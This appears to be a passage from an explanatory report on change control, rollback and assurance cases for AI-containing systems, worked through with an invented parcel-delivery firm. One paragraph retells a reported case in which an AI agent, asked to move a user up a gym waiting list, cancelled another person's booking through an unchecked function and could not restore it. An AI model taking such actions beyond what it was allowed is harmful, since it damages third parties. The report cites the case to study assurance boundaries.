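Rolling back means returning to release 118 as a whole, because reverting only half of the change produces one of the bad combinations in the first table. Release 118 must still read any data that the new release has saved, and any supplier's model it relies on must still be available. Kim notes that OpenAI has scheduled several models, including GPT-4 and o1, to shut down on 23 October 2026. After that date, no customer can roll back to a release that needs one of them, so the firm has to test a replacement beforehand.

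People also need a way to reach the controls during a failure. Cloudflare secures its own systems with its own products, so a large outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. It has since built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

### Why rules, data and prompts need the same discipline

Many firms review every line of code but let a manager change a limit on a settings page or load a new data file without review. The Cloudflare file was data, and it did as much harm as faulty code could have. Sculley and colleagues argued in 2015 that configuration should go through full code review, that differences between versions should be easy to see, and that software should check basic facts such as the number of features. Checking the number of features could have stopped the Cloudflare file, which had more than 200 when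 about 60 was normal.

Old rules need to be removed as well as reviewed. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. At the parcel firm, one wrong setting could reactivate a rule that was switched off last winter.

*AI Assurance* (2026) describes prompts as behavioural specifications that a new model may interpret differently. A single request may pass through several prompts, for example to check safety, classify the request and format the reply. The paper recommends retesting each prompt when the model changes and treating the model change as its own release. Yu and colleagues' findings support this, since the same update moved the results for two prompts in opposite directions.

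*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio switches to a new model. Staff run a set of tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then run regression tests on the current workload and add any new failures to the set. The first migration took a couple of months, and the method cut this to a couple of weeks. The company had no comparison group, so some of the reduction may have come from experience.

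*Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) reports interviews with ten senior experts at four companies that write software for machines and devices. Some teams at these companies keep prompts in version-controlled repositories and review them as formal documents. The interviews show that such firms consider the practice workable but don't measure whether it prevents faults.

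The main objection to this procedure is that it is too slow. Cloudflare distributed its feature file quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly, and the parcel firm can't spend a week testing this morning's road closures. For data that changes daily, software can run most of the procedure. It can check the file's size and range, look for duplicates, plan a few routes with the file before the rest, and return to the previous file if anything fails. The contract limits how long the firm can use the previous file, because traffic data expires after 24 hours. A new rule or prompt is rarely so urgent and can go through the whole procedure.

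### Owners, sign-off and the people who use the system

Every item in the manifest, including the road map and the prompts, needs a named owner. Both the team making a change and the owners of the components that receive the changed output should approve it, because only those owners know what they have tuned to the old version. To keep approval from becoming automatic, each owner can name the test that shows their component still works. Cloudflare requires every team that owns a service to define in advance what counts as a successful release, how the release will proceed and what to do if it fails. Rollback should need fewer approvals than release, so that whoever is on duty can stop the harm at once.

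The dispatcher needs preparation too. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on how people can perform worse after the model they work with improves. Suppose she has learned that forecasts tend to be too high, so she approves routes that are forecast to reach a customer one minute after the deadline. Such deliveries were late 25% of the time with the old model but are late 60% of the time with the new one, and she has no reason to change her habit unless somebody tells her. Shadow running lets her compare the two sets of forecasts before she has to rely on the new ones.

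General models of organisational change offer limited help with changing one component without breaking the others. *From Challenge to Change* (Tavantzis, Lambiase and colleagues, 2025) reviews such models for software organisations adopting AI. John Kotter's widely used model sets out a fixed sequence of steps, and critics consider it inflexible and too brief on why employees resist change. Newer frameworks cover resistance but omit problems particular to AI, such as over-reliance and ethical concerns.

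Tavantzis and colleagues propose a framework with nine dimensions, including communication, leadership, and governance and ethics. They asked 105 practitioners to divide an imaginary $100 among the nine. Training received 15.2% and the design of an AI strategy 15.1%, while an equal split would have given each dimension 11.1%. These results show how important practitioners consider each dimension, but they don't show which ones make a change succeed.

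The framework deliberately covers only the early stage of adoption. Later, when a firm is on its tenth forecaster, each update can again make what the staff have learned slightly wrong. The firm needs to brief the dispatcher at every release that changes what she sees, and repeat the planted-fault test to see whether she still checks the routes.

### Change control in law

Regulators have to decide which changes need a fresh review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device obtain approval for certain future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then carry them out without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan. The FDA also asks how the planned changes would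 affect one another, which reviewers would miss if they assessed each change separately.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

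The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The Act's definition of substantial modification refers to the whole system, so a new rule or prompt can qualify just as a new model can. For example, a rule that gave the hardest routes to the drivers with the fastest records could make the parcel system high-risk. The impact analysis should therefore cover whether a change alters the system's purpose, even when every component still meets its contract.

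## Arguing that the whole system is fit for use

After an update, someone has to decide whether evidence from the old release still supports the new one. This is much easier if the firm has written down what each piece of evidence was meant to show. An assurance case records this as part of a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

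Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common three-part layout for a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes a fact. An argument explains why that fact is a reason to believe the claim. People usually break a large claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence. They also need to write down their assumptions, which are conditions that an argument depends on but the evidence doesn't establish.

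In an invented case, the parcel firm wants to support the claim "no driver exceeds ten hours".

| Smaller claim (invented) | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The rule set passes no route planned above the limit | A proof that covers every branch of the rule | Planned hours include loading, parking and every stop |
| Actual hours rarely exceed planned hours by more than the margin | Statistics from the vans' logs | Future roads, weather and routes resemble those in the logs |
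| No van leaves on a route that skipped the rule | Decision records, and attempts to get round the rule | Collections added during the day also go through the rule |

This table omits the optimiser's proof that its plan is within 3% of the best because that proof supports a claim about cost. It doesn't help to show that drivers finish on time, and a more thorough search can make overruns more likely.

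### How long a shift the firm can plan

The claim is about actual hours, but the proof covers only planned ones. Suppose that actual hours differ from planned hours by a normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 minutes. A normal distribution has no upper end, so no limit on planned hours makes an overrun impossible. The firm therefore has to restate the claim as a rate, such as at most 1 overrun in 1,000 shifts. One value in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average, so the planned limit is

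600 − 3.09 × 20 = 538.2 minutes

or about 8 hours 58 minutes. The firm's nine-hour rule just misses the target, with about 1.35 overruns per 1,000 shifts planned right up to the limit. Even at the target rate, 30 vans working 250 days a year could have seven or eight overruns. Whoever is responsible for the drivers has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The 20-minute figure applies to routes picked in advance, but the optimiser tends to pick routes whose hours the forecast underestimates (the optimiser's curse). If it picks the route with the shortest forecast from ten equally long routes with independent errors, that route runs more than 62 minutes over plan in about 1% of cases (1 − 0.999¹⁰), which is ten times the target.

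The firm can allow for this by limiting the chance that each route's error exceeds the margin. The chosen route can overrun only if at least one of the routes compared has an error that large, and the chance of that is no more than the sum of the chances for each route. With ten routes, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each therefore keeps the chance of an overrun to at most 1 in 1,000.

| Routes compared | Margin needed | Limit on planned hours |
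|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 min | 8 h 58 min |
| 10 | 75 min | 8 h 45 min |
| 1,000 | 96 min | 8 h 24 min |
| 1,000,000 | 120 min | 8 h 00 min |

These limits hold however the errors are related, provided each route's error follows the same normal distribution. They are probably too strict for a real optimiser, because most of the routes it compares share many legs and therefore many errors. The lower rows also assume that the normal distribution holds for errors far more extreme than any the firm could check against its logs.

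The firm would do better to measure errors only on the routes that the vans drove. If those routes run 10 minutes over plan on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the limit is 600 − 10 − 61.8 minutes, or about 8 hours 48 minutes. The firm has to repeat the measurement when it changes the optimiser, since a different search can select routes with different errors.

The assumption of normal errors also needs checking. Suppose one shift in 500 includes a breakdown that adds two hours. Among shifts planned at more than eight hours, breakdowns alone would then cause two overruns per 1,000. Planning every shift below eight hours would be an expensive remedy for a rare event, so the midday progress reports proposed in the hazard analysis are a better one. Without assuming normal errors, the firm would need logs of about 3,000 independent shifts with no overruns to support the target, by the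 rule of three. Thirty vans would complete that many shifts in 100 days, but the shifts would not be independent because the vans share the same weather.

### Proving safety around a neural network

Aircraft researchers have faced a harder version of this problem. Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a neural network called TaxiNet to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, and its angle to that line, from a camera image. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. Engineers can model the controller and the aircraft's movement, but not every image the camera might produce.

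In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it mistook one position or heading for another. For example, it recognised a straight heading 67.5% of the time and a heading to the right 51.6%. A model checker then used these figures to calculate the chance that the system would break each safety requirement within a given number of steps.

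The calculation assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same in operation. It also gives a probability of zero to mistakes that never appeared in the images. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.14% on the rate of that mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but these also left out the unobserved mistakes. The software also could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

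In a second study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used assume-guarantee reasoning. They removed the network and used an algorithm to work out the weakest assumption about its estimates that would keep the aircraft safe, meaning one that restricts the estimates no more than safety requires. They then proved that simplified models of the controller and the aircraft met both safety requirements whenever the assumption held.

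The network doesn't have to be accurate to satisfy the assumption. At the start of a journey, for instance, three estimates all make the controller steer straight on, so confusing them does no harm. In the coarsest model, a monitor with only 7 states could check the assumption, although the controller and aircraft together had 99.

The researchers considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. They instead proposed checking its estimates during operation and aborting if a sequence breaks the assumption. They again used the probabilities from the 11,108 images to calculate the chance of an abort, which approached 100% as the journey got longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The proof covers the aircraft's safety only until the system aborts, so an airport would still need evidence that aborting is safe when another aircraft is close behind.

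### Changing conditions and changing components

Both studies pooled all the images, which can hide a run of errors with the same cause. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Suppose that half of all journeys take place in the dark, and that errors are independent within each lighting condition. The pooled accuracy is about 72.6%, so treating all errors as independent gives a 2.1% chance of three wrong headings in a row. The true chance is 9.8% in the dark and under 0.1% in bright light, which averages 4.9%.

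Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table of probabilities for each condition and analyse a journey as a sequence of scenarios, such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one. For each scenario, b lists the chance of an error from every possible starting state, and A gives the chances of ending in each safe state. Two scenarios in a row combine as

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second equation adds the chance of an error in the first scenario to the chance of reaching the second scenario safely and then having an error there. Further rules bound the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown. The researchers applied the method to the taxiing system and to a simulated small racing car. Somebody still has to identify the relevant conditions and collect representative data for each, and the method doesn't cover a condition, such as fog, if it was left out.

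The parcel firm could similarly use separate standard deviations for dry and snowy days, instead of 20 minutes for both. If the standard deviation rises to 40 minutes in snow, a shift planned at 8 hours 58 minutes has about a 6% chance of overrunning on a snowy day.

The 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* extends the approach to systems that contain large pretrained models. It argues that engineers should verify how data is converted between components, as well as the contracts and interfaces. A conversion can produce output in the correct format and still change the meaning of the data, as when the parcel firm's language model turned 3 p.m. into 03:00.

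The agenda also suggests that engineers may not need to verify the whole system again after an update if the new component meets the same contracts and its interfaces and conversions keep their required properties. This would save a great deal of work, but it works only if the contracts include everything that other components rely on. The parcel firm's improved forecaster more than doubled late deliveries because the text messages relied on a bias that was not in any contract.

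### Adding up different kinds of evidence

The confidence gained from a proof, a set of logs and a week of road tests has no common unit. Farrell and colleagues conclude in their 2026 workshop report that how to combine the outputs of different verification techniques "remains an open question". They ask whether different techniques justify different levels of confidence, whether anyone can calculate an overall level, and whether the techniques check the same property. The discussions took place in 2024, but the agenda on pretrained models also lists combining evidence as a research challenge. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, had already called for probabilistic contracts to describe components that don't always meet their specifications.

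Engineers can still combine some of the evidence. The parcel firm could divide its allowance of 1 overrun in 1,000 equally between forecast errors and everything else, such as collections that a dispatcher adds without a check. The sum of the two rates is an upper bound on the overall overrun rate, whether or not the failures coincide. With half the allowance, the margin for forecast errors grows from 3.09 to 3.29 standard deviations, and the planned limit falls from 8 hours 58 minutes to 8 hours 54 minutes. But the sum covers only failures for which the firm has a rate, so it leaves out the chance that forecast errors aren't normally distributed or that the team has overlooked a kind of failure.

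Checking that all the evidence concerns the same property can matter more than the arithmetic. Suppose the rule set counts hours from when the van leaves, but a driver's day starts 20 minutes earlier with loading. A shift planned at 8 hours 58 minutes then leaves a margin of 42 minutes, and about 18 in 1,000 such shifts overrun. The proof of the rule and the forecast statistics are still correct, but they concern a shorter shift than the one in the claim.

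Farrell and colleagues describe two ways to combine verification techniques. Engineers can verify each subsystem with the technique that suits it and link the results through assumptions and guarantees. They can also apply several techniques to the same part and use the results of one to correct another. In one of their case studies, a robot handed table legs to a person, and researchers used the results of formal verification, simulation and physical experiments to improve the models and requirements used in each. This can reveal where two methods give conflicting results for the same handover, though it doesn't produce a single confidence figure.

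### Proposals for certifying the whole

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations. It calls this a legal rather than a scientific assessment. The framework divides an autonomous system into three layers and considers how to certify each.

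They also argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted, as well as what it did. A car might break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The parcel firm's records should likewise distinguish an overrun caused by a bridge closure missing from the map from one that a dispatcher accepted to deliver urgent medicine, because the first calls for a change to the map data and the second for a decision about the dispatcher's authority.

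Lee and colleagues argue that AI makes safety cases harder to build and maintain because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, there may be no trusted answers to test against, and a supplier may update a model in ways the system owner can't control. They offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and patterns for handling common problems such as repeated updates.

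When there are no trusted answers to check a system against, one pattern compares it with whatever it replaces. This is useful, but it supports only the weaker claim that the new system is better than the old one. If 5 in 1,000 of the dispatcher's own routes exceeded ten hours and 3 in 1,000 of the new system's routes do, the new system is better but still misses the target of 1 in 1,000. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders. A single case can show that the templates are usable, but not whether they help people find faults they would otherwise miss.

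Before using any template, the firm has to decide what counts as the system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, argue that "the assurance boundary is relative". A model may be the whole system in one case and one component alongside its tools and checks in another. They cite press reports of a man in Australia who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking software didn't check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front of the queue and then could not restore that person's booking.

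An assurance case for the AI model alone would have left out the booking software's missing check. A case for the booking software alone might have relied on the assumption that people would only use its ordinary screens, which didn't offer this action. So when a component's case is used as evidence in a larger one, its assumptions have to become claims that somebody checks. For the parcel firm, a claim about drivers' hours has to include loading and the dispatcher's changes, even if the software team considers both outside its system.

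### What the standards cover

Certifiers usually rely on standards, but Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most standards said little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. Their examples include ISO 26262, which adapts the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. Where the robotics standards on their list deal with interaction, it is mostly between a robot and a person, or between a robot and the gripper on its arm. Neither is much like the interaction between an optimiser and a forecaster whose errors it selects. Engineers also could not simply convert the written standards into formal specifications for software to check.

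An assessor should also look at documents that address AI or autonomy more directly, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, UL 4600 on autonomous products, and joint ISO and IEC work on functional safety and AI. For any standard a supplier cites, the assessor should ask which clauses require evidence about components working together, because a certificate for the travel-time model alone doesn't support a claim about drivers' hours. The assessor should also ask which release of the system the supplier assessed against those clauses.

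### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|
| What is the claim, and for which use? | "The system is safe", with no rate, place or operating conditions |
| Which release produced each piece of evidence? | Results come from an earlier version, and nobody has explained why they still apply |
| What evidence covers the components running together? | Every report is about a single component |
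| Does the evidence cover the cases the system selects? | The forecast errors come from randomly chosen routes |
| Do the important words mean the same throughout? | "Hours" includes loading in one report but not in another |
| Who would notice if an assumption stopped being true? | The assumption has no owner and no check |
| What happens when a check fails? | The case assumes that the fallback is safe, without any tests |
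| Which results count against the claim? | The case mentions no failed tests and no doubts |

An assessor with little time can pick one assumption and look for a case where it fails. At the parcel firm, she might ask a dispatcher to use a test copy of the system to add two collections to a van that is already out, and see whether the rule set checks the new shift. If it doesn't, the proof about planned hours covers only the routes as they were when the vans left the depot in the morning.

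Despite one gap, she could still approve the system, either on condition that nobody adds collections after departure or only for districts where the firm has enough logs. The approval should state which release it covers and which changes would end it, so that the firm can't put a new optimiser into service based on the old one's record.
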